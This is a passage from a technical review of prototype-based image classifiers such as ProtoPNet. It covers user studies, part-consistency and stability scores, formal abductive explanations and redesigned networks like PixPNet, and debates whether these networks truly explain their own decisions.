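They also simplified ProtoTree by showing participants most of the path through the decision tree and leaving them only the last two decisions, which they made by judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly, so their poor results with ProtoTree probably came from difficulty judging the resemblances rather than from misunderstanding trees.

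### Do people and networks rate similarity alike?

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the two halves of each match looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, so if anything, people gave lower ratings to the matches that the network scored higher.

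Neither ProtoPNet result is statistically significant. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, match what a correlation over only ten data points would give, and a sample that small could miss even a fairly strong relationship. The results therefore don't support the idea that ProtoPNet's scores follow human judgement, but they are only weak evidence against it.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a network without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. They rated their own understanding between fair and good, and lowered that rating slightly after learning how they had done.

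### Clear prototypes, doubtful resemblances

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to several features of *HIVE*. They argued that fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people attach different meanings to the numbers, and that ProtoPNet's rectangles can include areas the heatmap doesn't mark. Their own study outlined only the areas where the heatmap exceeded 70%, and asked participants to choose between pictures instead of rating them.

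They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars and a set of seven animal groups such as foxes and wolves. For comparison they included ACE, a method that groups similar image segments but doesn't classify. The participants, again from Mechanical Turk, first had to pass a qualification test, and two of every ten questions had known answers to catch careless work. Davoodi and colleagues report the number of judgements and not the number of people. There were three tasks:

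- Participants saw prototypes from two networks and chose the one that marked an identifying part of the subject and nothing else. They could also answer "both" or "none". This task covered 1,304 pairs.
- They saw two matches, each a prototype beside the region it matched, and chose the match whose regions were conceptually closer, again with "both" and "none" as options. This task covered 1,984 comparisons, all with prototypes that were important to the classification.
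- They saw the ten strongest matches for a photograph, each with a class number and a confidence value relative to the strongest match, and guessed which class the network had chosen. This task covered 607 explanations.

| Method | Prototypes judged clear (%) | Matches judged alike (%) | Network's class guessed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
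| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | not applicable |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

The middle column is the strongest evidence against "this looks like that". Participants accepted fewer than half of each network's matches as alike, although these were the matches that mattered most to its classifications. ProtoPNet was only ten points ahead of ACE. The wording of the instructions may have lowered the figures. Participants read that they should choose the closer match before they read that they could answer "both", so they may have passed over an acceptable match because the one beside it was better. But in the first task, which used almost the same format, they accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes.

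The low figures also don't show that the networks compared unlike parts. The outlines came from the heatmaps, so a misplaced heatmap would have led participants to judge regions that the network hadn't compared.

Participants could have succeeded in the third task without looking at the birds. The instructions told them to look at the class numbers, and for ProtoPNet they could usually have answered by finding the number with the most confidence beside it. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only photographs for which the network's ten strongest prototypes gave the same answer as the full set, which was true of only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. The 96% for ProtoPNet therefore shows that people can follow the final addition when ten prototypes are enough. They can do this even if they reject most of the resemblances being added up.

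A network can be accurate even if its prototypes don't resemble what they match, as the bird classifier with car prototypes showed. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on the seven animal groups with one prototype each, and it reached about 88% accuracy, though the prototypes looked very little like the matched regions. To be classified correctly, a photograph of a fox only has to be closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if it is far from all of them.

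### Replacing the judges with labelled body parts

User studies take time, and their results depend on who takes part. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores that a program can compute from the 15 body parts labelled in CUB-200-2011. For each prototype and photograph, the program draws a fixed-size box around the peak of the enlarged similarity map and lists the labelled parts inside it.

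The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that keep returning to the same part. For each part i, the program computes

a_i = (photographs with part i inside the box) / (photographs in which part i is visible)

over the test photographs of the prototype's own species. The prototype counts as consistent if its largest a_i reaches a set threshold. If the throat is visible in 25 photographs and falls inside the box in 22 of them, its value is 0.88, which would pass a threshold of 0.8.

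The stability score, mentioned earlier, is the percentage of photographs in which slight noise leaves the list of parts unchanged.

Huang and colleagues report consistency scores for PartImageNet, a varied collection of photographs with labelled parts, in the supplement to the 2023 conference version. Across five backbones, ProtoPNet scored between 10.6% and 27.3%, and TesNet between 23.9% and 48.1%. They also computed stability in three ways on the bird photographs with a ResNet-34 backbone. One requires the old and new boxes to overlap by at least 80%, whatever parts they contain, and another replaces random noise with adversarial noise.

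| Network | Same parts, random noise (%) | Boxes overlap by 80% (%) | Same parts, adversarial noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 65.4 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| ProtoPool | 57.6 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0 | 41.4 | 36.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8 | 35.1 | 26.2 |
| ProtoTree | 21.6 | 18.2 | 16.4 |

These scores are repeatable, and they can expose a prototype that marks a wing in one photograph and a foot in the next. A high score is harder to interpret. A prototype that always landed on empty sky would get a perfect stability score, because its box would contain no parts before or after noise was added. Its consistency score would be zero, so the two scores are best read together. Conversely, a box that moved by a few pixels would count as unstable if one labelled point crossed its edge. Both scores also take the box's position from the enlarged similarity map, so a low score can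 come from a bad map as well as a bad prototype.

The scores also do not follow human judgement closely. ProtoTree was by far the least stable network, yet participants rated its prototypes the second clearest. Both can be true because a picture of a bird's head can be clear even if the prototype later matches a tail. ProtoPNet came second for likeness but fourth of these five for stability. The comparison is rough because Davoodi and colleagues used a smaller backbone and included cars and other animals.

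### Measuring consistency on PRP maps

Schlinge and colleagues avoided upsampling by drawing the box around the top 5% of pixels in a PRP map. Consistency was still low for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet, though slightly higher for PIPNet. They conclude that a prototype may represent one coherent concept in a single photograph but usually represents several across the test set.

Their formula makes this conclusion less secure. Schlinge and colleagues average over the parts, whereas Huang and colleagues look for the one part that a prototype marks most often. If the average runs over all 15 parts, a prototype that always marked only the throat would score 1/15, or about 7%, while a box that always contained the whole bird would score 100%. We would then expect a low score from a precise prototype as well as an inconsistent one.

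The result also depends on the accuracy of the PRP maps. To check them, Schlinge and colleagues added noise outside the box and measured how much the matches changed. The maps captured PIPNet's matches best and ProtoPool's worst, and ProtoPNet's prototypes responded to wider areas than the maps showed. PIPNet was also the most stable network when the researchers changed the colours of the whole photograph, compressed it and blurred it, as expected, since its training rewards ignoring such changes.

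### Letting users split a mixed prototype

A prototype that marks heads in some photographs and wings in others is hard to understand, even when each match is drawn well. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) proposes splitting such prototypes with a method called YoursProtoP. The method builds on PIP-Net, which shows each prototype as a row of the ten image patches that activate it most. The paper defines a prototype as inconsistent if these patches include at least two groups, of two or more patches each, that show different visual features.

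1. The user looks at the patches and labels each one as concept A, concept B or something else.
2. The program copies the part of the network that computes the prototype, along with its weights in the last layer, so that there are two identical prototypes.
3. It trains one copy to respond to the A patches and the other to the B patches, and freezes the rest of the network. PIP-Net's softmax makes the two activations compete. For patches that belong to neither concept, the program penalises both copies if their activation rises above about 0.1.
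4. It gives the two prototypes new weights in the last layer and trains those weights for one pass through the data.

The user study had 54 participants recruited through Prolific, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. They worked on ten prototypes per dataset, and the program split the prototypes while they waited. The table shows how many prototypes they judged inconsistent at the start, how many of the split prototypes they judged more consistent, and how often two users gave a patch the same label.

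| Dataset | Inconsistent before (%) | More consistent after (%) | Agreement between users (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89 | 6:09 |
| Cars | 86.1 | 84.2 | 87 | 9:45 |
| Pets | 70.6 | 80.4 | 50 | 7:58 |

A program chose the ten prototypes whose patches fell into the most widely separated groups, so the first column shows that people usually agree with the program about the worst cases, not how common mixed prototypes are. The second column is encouraging, but participants were judging the results of their own work, and the study had no comparison, such as a prototype split at random. An automatic version of the procedure, tested on birds without human labels, raised the purity of the ten selected prototypes from 0.84 to 0.90, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. In a separate test on computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

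The low agreement on pets suggests that some of these prototypes mixed more than two concepts, or that people divide a cat's face in different ways. If people do divide it differently, no single split is correct, which is an argument for letting each user make their own.

Unlike a caption or a better picture, splitting a prototype changes what the network computes, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses the concepts the user had in mind. If the patches labelled "head" mostly had sky behind them and those labelled "wing" mostly had leaves, the two copies could learn to separate sky from leaves, and the new rows of patches would still look neatly sorted into heads and wings.

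### Persuasive matches and faithful ones

The user studies measure plausibility and usefulness, not faithfulness. Participants judged 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes clear, but when Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the pixels that its heatmaps ranked highest, the scores barely changed. Although the two studies used different backbones and drew the regions differently, together they suggest that people can find a prototype clear even when the pixels it shows have little effect on the scores.

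An accurate explanation can still be hard for people to understand or accept. Wolf and colleagues designed their Shapley-value maps to be faithful, but the maps are hard to interpret. Some matches that participants rejected as dissimilar may have accurately shown what the network compared.

A user can believe a wrong prediction even when its explanation is faithful. The explanation shows why the network made the mistake, but the user still has to notice that the reason is bad. The participants in *HIVE* who accepted ProtoPNet's wrong predictions may therefore have seen faithful or unfaithful explanations, and their answers don't show which.

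None of these user studies showed participants PRP maps. Kim and colleagues used ProtoPNet's rectangles, Davoodi and colleagues used outlines of the heatmap, and YoursProtoP used cropped patches. The closest evidence is an informal observation by Schlinge and colleagues, who looked at PRP maps from their own networks. They could often guess a prototype's concept from one photograph, but the guess tended to fail when they compared the maps for the test and training photographs.

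People might well like PRP maps less than heatmaps, because scattered pixels are harder to name than a patch on a bird's head, but that wouldn't show that the maps are unfaithful. A more useful experiment would show one group the heatmap of a match and another group its PRP map, and ask both to predict whether covering the beak or recolouring the wing would lower the similarity score. The researchers could then make the change and compare the predictions with the new score.

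## Whether a prototype network explains its own decisions

Even a user who knows exactly which pixels produced a match, and agrees that the two parts look alike, still needs to know how much the match counted towards the class. According to Gautam and colleagues, a prototype network's class total is a linear combination of the similarity scores, so each prototype's contribution can be calculated exactly, without masking pixels or dividing up relevance under a chosen rule.

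The last layer also shows why one class beat another. Each prototype contributes its score multiplied by its weight towards the winning class minus its weight towards the losing class. These contributions sum to the winning class's lead, apart from any constants the layer adds.

Some of these terms can be negative. Elhadri and colleagues write that the weights must be positive, but the training that Schlinge and colleagues describe only discourages negative weights. A full account of a decision may therefore include prototypes that counted against the chosen species.

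### What the strongest matches leave out

A full account of one bird classification would list 2,000 scores and their weights, but users usually see only the few strongest matches. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show what this can hide. In the example, a small network with five prototypes tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. Its backbone turns a photograph into four latent patches.

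| Prototype | Score | Weight, emperor | Weight, royal | Points, emperor | Points, royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | | | | 47 | 115 |

The network outputs "royal penguin". If the display shows only the strongest match, the user sees a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8 and will probably take the beak as the reason for that output.

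Suppose that in another photograph the royal beak again scores 8, but the emperor beak scores 6 and the emperor neck patch scores 7. The royal total is still 115, but the emperor total rises to 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, so the network classifies the bird as an emperor penguin. The strongest match is the same in both photographs, so the user would see the same explanation for different classifications.

Ranking the matches by points instead of by score would not help here, because the royal beak's 80 points are the largest contribution in both photographs. It would, however, correct a different distortion in how Soria and colleagues describe the first photograph. They call the royal crests absent because their score is only 2, but with a weight of 15 the crests contribute 30 of the royal penguin's 115 points.

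### An explanation that guarantees the class

Soria and colleagues borrow their remedy from formal explainable AI, a field that looks for explanations with provable properties. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input that is sufficient for the output. For an image classifier the facts are usually pixel values, so that any image containing those pixels would get the same class. An abductive latent explanation uses facts about the latent patches instead. If v is the photograph to be explained, f(v) its grid of latent patches and c its class, the explanation must satisfy

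for every image x: if φ(f(x), f(v)) holds, then the network assigns x to class c

where φ is the condition that the grid of x agrees with the recorded facts about the grid of v. A list of every similarity in the grid always meets this definition, so the difficulty is to find a short one.

The simplest method follows ProtoPNet's own ranking of matches:

1. Add the highest-scoring prototype that is not yet on the list, and record its score.
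2. Assume that every prototype off the list scores somewhere between 0 and the lowest score on the list.
3. For each rival class, choose the values in that range that would help the rival most. An unlisted prototype gets the highest allowed value if its weight towards the rival is at least as large as its weight towards the predicted class, and 0 otherwise.
4. Stop if the predicted class still beats every rival. If it doesn't, go back to step 1.

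In the penguin example, the list starts with the royal beak at 8, so the other four prototypes could score anything up to 8. The emperor penguin does best if the emperor beak, emperor neck patch and black back score 8 and the royal crests score 0. It would then have 216 points to the royal penguin's 120, so the royal beak score alone doesn't guarantee a royal penguin classification. The next prototype is the emperor neck patch at 3, which caps the remaining three at 3. The values most favourable to the emperor now give it 81 points and the royal penguin 95, so the procedure stops.

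Two prototypes therefore guarantee "royal penguin", even though one of them is a feature of emperor penguins. That prototype is included because its score is the second highest, which rules out a strong match with any other prototype. A user who saw the two pictures without being told about this limit would be puzzled by the neck patch and would miss why the explanation guarantees the classification.

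### How many prototypes a guarantee takes

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of prototypes the procedure needed for all test images, for those the network classified correctly, and for those it misclassified.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | All images | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
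| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in sample |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

A guaranteed explanation of a bird's species takes 239 matches on average, about 12% of the prototypes. On CIFAR-100 it takes nearly all of them. The average is below ten only for the digits, and Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations for their models are misleading. The averages don't quite establish that, because a few very long explanations can raise an average. The average for correctly classified cars is 12.3, for example, but many individual explanations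 may need fewer than ten matches.

The bird figure, an average of 239, is surprisingly high. In an ideal ProtoPNet, each prototype would have a weight of 1 towards its own species and 0 towards all others. If the ten highest scores for a photograph all came from the predicted species, those ten would be enough, because a rival also has ten prototypes and none of them could exceed the lowest of those scores. The trained network is therefore far from this ideal. Prototypes of other species may rank among the strongest matches, or the weights towards other species may not be small enough. If 1,761 unlisted prototypes each favoured a rival by a weight of only 0.01 and could score up to 1, they would add as much as 17.6 points in the rival's favour, more than two and a half times what the woodpecker's head contributed.

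The worst case may also be impossible in any real photograph. The procedure sets each unlisted score to its most damaging value independently, so it would allow a penguin whose beak closely matches both species. A guarantee could therefore need fewer prototypes than the procedure calculates.

Soria and colleagues reduce this excess with geometry. If a latent patch is close to the royal beak prototype, it cannot also be close to the emperor beak prototype unless the two prototypes are near each other. By the triangle inequality,

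| d(z, p) − d(p, q) | ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

where d is the distance between two vectors, z is a latent patch and p and q are prototypes. If z is 0.1 from the royal beak, and the two beak prototypes are 0.9 apart, then z is between 0.8 and 1.0 from the emperor beak. ProtoPNet's formula turns that into a similarity between 0.69 and 0.94. One recorded distance thus limits the patch's similarity to every prototype in the network. A tighter version treats each recorded distance as a sphere around a prototype and works out a smaller sphere that must contain the patch, but on some of the larger images it ran past a two-day limit.

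These explanations consist of pairs of one latent patch and one prototype. The program adds pairs until the class is certain, then removes any that aren't needed. On CIFAR-10, where each image is a single latent patch, so the counts are directly comparable, correct classifications needed 6.6 pairs on average instead of 36.9 prototypes. The bird images have 49 patches each, and correct classifications needed 671 pairs. For misclassified birds, the explanation had to include all 98,000 pairs.

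Both methods needed longer explanations for wrong answers, and Soria and colleagues suggest using the length as a sign of uncertainty. This is likely because wrong answers tend to win by a narrow margin, which scores left out of the explanation could easily overturn. If so, the margin might indicate uncertainty almost as well, and it is available without any search.

### How much should a short explanation promise?

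Soria and colleagues concede that explanations this large are arguably unreadable, and regard this as a finding about prototype networks rather than a fault in their method. But their standard is much stricter than the one people apply to each other's explanations. A birdwatcher who says "it's a woodpecker, look at the head" is giving her main reason, not claiming that any bird with that head is a woodpecker whatever the rest of it looks like. She expects the listener to ask if something else looks odd.

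A weaker requirement is that the displayed matches alone should lead to the same answer as all the matches together. When Davoodi and colleagues selected photographs for their user study, ProtoPool's ten strongest prototypes seldom met this requirement on birds. A shortened explanation can therefore fail even without an imaginary second photograph for comparison.

Showing the evidence for the strongest rival class as well would easily fix much of this problem. In the penguin example, a user who saw 115 points against 47 for one photograph and 115 against 137 for the other would not confuse them. Chen and colleagues did this in their original paper, where they showed the evidence for the red-bellied woodpecker beside that for a rival species, the red-cockaded woodpecker. For birds, this means showing about twenty matches, ten for each species, and a single line could summarize the small remaining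 weights.

The complete sum over all prototypes is exact no matter which matches the display shows. The formal results are evidence against treating the few matches a user sees as the whole reason for the decision.

### Rudin's case for models that supply their own account

The decision claim matters beyond bird photographs because it is central to the argument for replacing post-hoc explanations. Rudin (2018) makes that argument for areas such as medicine and criminal justice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that imitates a black box, which is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or kept secret by its owner. She reasons that a perfect imitation could replace the original. If the imitation is right only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

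An explanation can also match a black box's answers and still give the wrong reasons for them. In Rudin's example, a program predicts whether people will be arrested again, using their age and criminal record but not their race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model built to imitate the program could reproduce its predictions using race. A judge who read the explanation "predicted to be arrested because they are black" would wrongly conclude that the program uses race.

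Rudin also criticises saliency maps. For a photograph of a husky, the map for "Siberian husky" and the map for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A map can show which parts of an image a network used without showing how it used them, and researchers hide this problem when they publish only the map for the correct class.

Her alternative is a model whose form makes it understandable, and she holds that this need not reduce accuracy. What counts as understandable depends on the field. For images, she starts from how experts explain a classification to each other, by pointing to parts of the picture and saying why they matter. Her example of a network that works this way is ProtoPNet, which she co-developed. She writes that its prototypes and weighted similarities are "the actual computations of the model".

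That is true of the similarities and the weights, but not of the heatmaps beside them in her illustration of the clay-colored sparrow. A person has to interpret the heatmaps, and she is suitably careful in the caption, writing that the top prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head" with a typical head.

Rudin was also more confident about artifacts than later evidence supports. She discusses a chest X-ray network that had picked up the word "portable" on images from a certain type of machine, and claims that with an interpretable model the problem would never have gone unnoticed. But in the traffic-sign experiments, ProtoPNet's own display only vaguely indicated the yellow square.

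Her essay was published before the main criticisms of ProtoPNet, so it does not address them. ProtoPNet's developers later responded partly by changing the design. Chen and Rudin, for example, co-wrote *This Looks Like Those*, which presents a method that shows several patches for each prototype.

### Does the account begin too late?

The penguin example is easy to follow because its prototypes have names such as "royal beak". Soria and colleagues added those names for their readers, and note that training neither uses nor produces them. Without the names, the explanation is that the fourth latent patch scored 8 against the fourth prototype, a vector from some training photograph. The calculation is still exact, but someone has to look at the photograph and decide what the vector represents before the score explains anything about penguins.

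The main objection to calling prototype networks self-explaining is that the backbone turns the photograph into vectors, in a way nobody can follow, before the readable part of the computation begins. Schlinge and colleagues call these networks intrinsically interpretable but describe the backbone as a black-box network, and each description is accurate for a different part of the model.

Comparing a prototype network with an ordinary ResNet classifier strengthens the objection, because the ResNet's last layer is linear too. The ResNet averages each channel over the grid, multiplies the averages by weights and adds the results to get a class score. Anyone can read off exactly how much each channel contributed to that score, but hardly anyone would call the ResNet a self-explaining model.

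| Part of the account | ProtoPNet | Ordinary ResNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How much each score adds to the class total | Exact | Exact |
| What each score measures | Closeness of one latent patch to a patch from a known training photograph | Average of one channel over the whole grid |
| Which pixels produced the score | Needs a further method, such as upsampling or PRP | Needs a further method, such as LRP |
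| Which visual feature produced the score | Needs further tests | Needs further tests |

The main difference is in the second row. Other networks also have a linear last layer, but ProtoPNet's scores refer to real examples that the user can look at. How useful these examples are depends on whether they reveal what the network responded to. The bird classifier with car prototypes could have listed its contributions just as exactly, but the list would have been useless for explaining its decisions about birds.

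Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype networks with deep backbones are not explainable by design, because basing a decision on distances between latent vectors does not guarantee interpretability. They accept that a better map can show the network used the bird and not the branch. But a network can use the right part of the picture and still respond to a feature there that no person could describe, and in their view some matches remain unintelligible even after tests of colour, shape and texture. They also warn against ranking prototype networks by accuracy, because that could push researchers towards features that are more abstract and harder to understand. Xu-Darme is one of Soria's co-authors, so the formal results and this conclusion come partly from the same group.

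A defender can reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere. The birdwatcher cannot describe how her brain recognises a head, and nobody rejects her explanation for that reason. This partly answers the demand that a network explain its backbone completely, but it is a weaker defence of ProtoPNet. The birdwatcher's listener sees much as she does and can check her reason by looking, whereas looking at ProtoPNet's explanation can mislead, as with the red eye whose colour hardly affected the score.

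### What PRP does to the contrast

PRP seems to pose a problem for defenders of self-explaining models, because a network has not fully explained itself if users need a post-hoc method to interpret a match. Gautam and colleagues see no conflict. They classify LRP, on which PRP builds, as post-hoc, but maintain that PRP keeps the advantage of the self-explanatory architecture and improves the quality of its explanations.

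They can defend this view because ProtoPNet's own heatmap was never part of the decision. They point out that upsampling is "decoupled from the other steps" of ProtoPNet's training, which makes the upsampled heatmap a post-hoc explanation too. Choosing PRP therefore replaces one post-hoc explanation with another and doesn't change the scores, the weights or the link to a training photograph.

The highlighted pixels in "this looks like that" explanations were post-hoc all along. Rudin's warning that a separate explanation may be wrong without the user's knowledge applies to both the original heatmaps and PRP maps. PRP differs from the surrogate models she had in mind because it works backwards through the network's own weights instead of fitting a second model to the answers, but it can still assign relevance to an input with no influence. Her example of similar saliency maps for "husky" and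 "flute" also resembles the concern that PRP maps for different prototypes at the same grid position may look alike.

A prototype network still gives PRP a more specific score to explain than an ordinary classifier would. A map of the total score for a species mixes all the evidence for that species. ProtoPNet splits that total into separate scores, each with a known weight and a training photograph for comparison, so PRP has to explain only one match at a time. If the map is wrong, the user may misjudge what the prototype responds to but will still know exactly how much it contributed.

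### Two meanings of "interpretable"

The vocabulary is unsettled, even within the survey by Elhadri and colleagues. They started from 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet, selected 53 from 17 leading journals and conferences, and sorted the problems those papers report. In their conclusion they call prototype networks "intrinsically interpretable", but in their earlier proposals for future research they write that such networks are not intrinsically interpretable in practice, because the networks learn prototypes without guidance about what the prototypes mean.

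The two statements are compatible if the reasons for the label are considered separately. Elhadri and colleagues list three: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can confirm the first two by reading the network's design. The third is a claim about what a particular network learned, and most of the problems in the survey concern it. Prototypes can be redundant, mix several concepts, show background or match parts that look different to people. Researchers also lack a workable definition of a good prototype. The usual description, a part of the input that is reasonably small, sufficiently large and somewhat meaningful to humans, is described in the survey as "hardly actionable".

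One reported problem arises even when explanations are perfectly faithful. Because training involves chance, two networks trained on the same photographs can end up with different prototypes. The explanations could describe each network's computation exactly, and a user would still see different reasons for the same answer about the same bird. A doctor who hoped to learn from the matches which signs distinguish a disease would therefore have to check which signs still appear after the network is retrained.

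The survey also suggests why better displays alone will not settle the question. Fewer prototypes are easier to read, but more prototypes let the network learn more meaningful parts, and nobody knows how to find the best number. The explanation lengths that Soria and colleagues measured illustrate this trade-off, since explanations short enough to read often did not determine the class.

Hoffmann and colleagues take a position between Rudin's and that of Xu-Darme and colleagues. They see no value in a description that does not match the model's internal reasoning, and they conclude from their compression experiment that there may be a gap between ProtoPNet's interpretability mechanism and its decision mechanism. Still, they recommend caution rather than abandoning the approach. Xu-Darme and colleagues ask whether the design guarantees an understandable explanation, and it clearly does not.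 Whether the explanations are useful often enough depends on the network, the images and how serious a mistake would be.

The choice of word could matter in practice, because Rudin proposes a possible rule for certain high-stakes decisions that would forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Applying the rule would require deciding whether a prototype network is an interpretable model or a black box. A linear last layer cannot be the criterion, because an ordinary ResNet also has one. Rudin does not expect a single definition of interpretability and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. ProtoPNet is transparent from the similarity scores onward, but how far a user can trust its account of the earlier steps has to be tested for each trained network.

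## Networks redesigned so that their prototype matches can be trusted

PRP can map a match better, but it doesn't change the match itself. If a latent patch depends on most of the photograph, even a perfect map will show evidence scattered across that whole area. Researchers have also tried changing the network. Some designs make a match depend on a smaller area, and others train the network to match parts that look alike to people. A design that repairs one of the three claims usually does little for the other two.

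### Limiting the receptive field

The most direct way to fix the location claim is to use a backbone in which each latent patch can depend on only a small part of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues built such a network, PixPNet (pixel-grounded prototypical part network). They cut an ordinary backbone off at an earlier layer, because each additional layer widens the receptive field. VGG-13, for example, has five pooling layers. By the formula given earlier, its receptive field is 76 pixels wide after the fourth and 156 pixels wide after the fifth.

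Cutting the backbone too early leaves features too simple to tell birds apart. To find a compromise, Carmichael and colleagues tested seven backbones at several layers on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They favoured a cut-off if no alternative had both a smaller receptive field and higher accuracy.

PixPNet also replaces the upsampled heatmap. It computes the exact block of pixels that each latent patch depends on, called the patch's receptive field, and the explanation shows the whole block for the best-matching patch. To make a heatmap, it gives each pixel the highest similarity among the patches whose receptive fields contain it. A pixel in the receptive fields of two patches with similarities of 4.2 and 1.3 would get 4.2.

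This gives a guarantee that no ordinary ProtoPNet can offer. If someone alters only pixels outside the block, the matched patch keeps exactly the same vector, so the prototype's score cannot fall. An adversarial attack could still create a stronger match elsewhere. The guarantee applies only to the block as a whole, and the mapping doesn't show which pixels inside it mattered.

PixPNet also changes the decision claim. It replaces the trained linear layer with a sum of each species' ten similarity scores. A full explanation of one species' total therefore has 10 numbers, compared with 4,000 in the original ProtoPNet (2,000 scores and 2,000 weights). The change also removes the small weights between prototypes and other species, which were one possible reason why guaranteed explanations of ProtoPNet's bird classifications were so long, and it saves up to 100 epochs of training.

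### What the smaller field gains and costs

Carmichael and colleagues compared ways of mapping a match to pixels using the relevance ordering test from the work on PRP. The test starts with random pixels and restores those of the photograph in the order that a map ranks them. The table shows the percentage of pixels that had to be restored before the prototype's score returned to its original value, so lower is better. The bird photographs were uncropped. PRP appears only for the ResNets because its code doesn't support the other backbones.

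| Backbone, cut off after | Average receptive field (% of photograph) | Accuracy (%) | PixPNet's mapping (% of pixels) | Upsampling (% of pixels) | PRP (% of pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 | – |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 | – |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 | – |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 | – |
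| ResNet-18, second stage | 15.4 | 57.2 | 4.1 | 96.8 | 25.4 |
| ResNet-50, third stage | 69.8 | 76.6 | 72.8 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

PixPNet's mapping won every comparison, largely because it ranks all the pixels in the best patch's receptive field first. Once those pixels are in place, the patch is the same as in the original photograph, so the score must be at least as high as it was for that photograph. The result confirms that the mapping marks an area large enough to contain the evidence, which the upsampled heatmap often fails to do.

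PRP did better than upsampling on ResNet-18, where it needed about a quarter as many pixels, but worse on ResNet-50, where it needed every pixel and the area under its curve was smaller (0.34 versus 0.42). The ResNet-50 result conflicts with the deletion tests of Xu-Darme and colleagues, in which PRP did best on ResNet-50. One possible reason is that PixPNet compares vectors by their angle, whereas PRP's channel rule divides relevance according to squared differences. The insertion test's random starting image may also have distorted the result. The ResNet-50 result is therefore weak evidence about PRP on an ordinary ProtoPNet.

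A small receptive field lowers accuracy. The most accurate PixPNet, with a ResNeXt backbone, classified 81.8% of the birds correctly, but its average receptive field covers 100% of the photograph. The versions with a VGG-13 or VGG-16 backbone and fields below 16% were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises to object parts "without sacrificing accuracy", but no single version clearly achieves both. Even so, the narrowest version in the table is about as accurate as the original ProtoPNet on uncropped photographs.

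The prototypes of that version marked the same labelled bird part much more consistently than ProtoPNet's (66.9% versus 24.9%), but noise changed the marked parts more often (45.0% stability versus 58.9%). Both scores use a box 72 pixels wide, whatever the size of the receptive field. That suits the narrow VGG-13, whose field is 76 pixels wide. VGG-16 after the fifth pooling layer had the highest consistency, at 69.5%, but there the box covers only about a ninth of a full receptive field, so the score largely does not measure the limit that the design is meant to provide.

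PixPNet does not strengthen the claim that the matched parts look alike, because the user learns only that the reason for a match lies somewhere within the block. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the similarity the network computes and the similarity people judge, and say that user studies are still needed.

Huang and colleagues proposed, alongside their consistency and stability scores, a network that addresses the same problem without narrowing the receptive field. They train its deep layers to keep the pattern of similarities found in its shallow layers. In the comparison by Carmichael and colleagues, this network scores higher than any PixPNet on consistency (73.2%), stability (73.5%) and accuracy (86.8%, on cropped photographs). But it omits prototype projection, so its prototypes no longer equal patches of particular training photographs, and its receptive field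 still covers the whole picture.

### Training the network to ignore the surroundings

Sacha and colleagues keep the backbone and its wide receptive field, and train the network not to use most of it. Their remedy adds a second pass to each training step:

1. The network processes the photograph as usual. The program picks a random prototype of the correct species and takes its similarity map, s.
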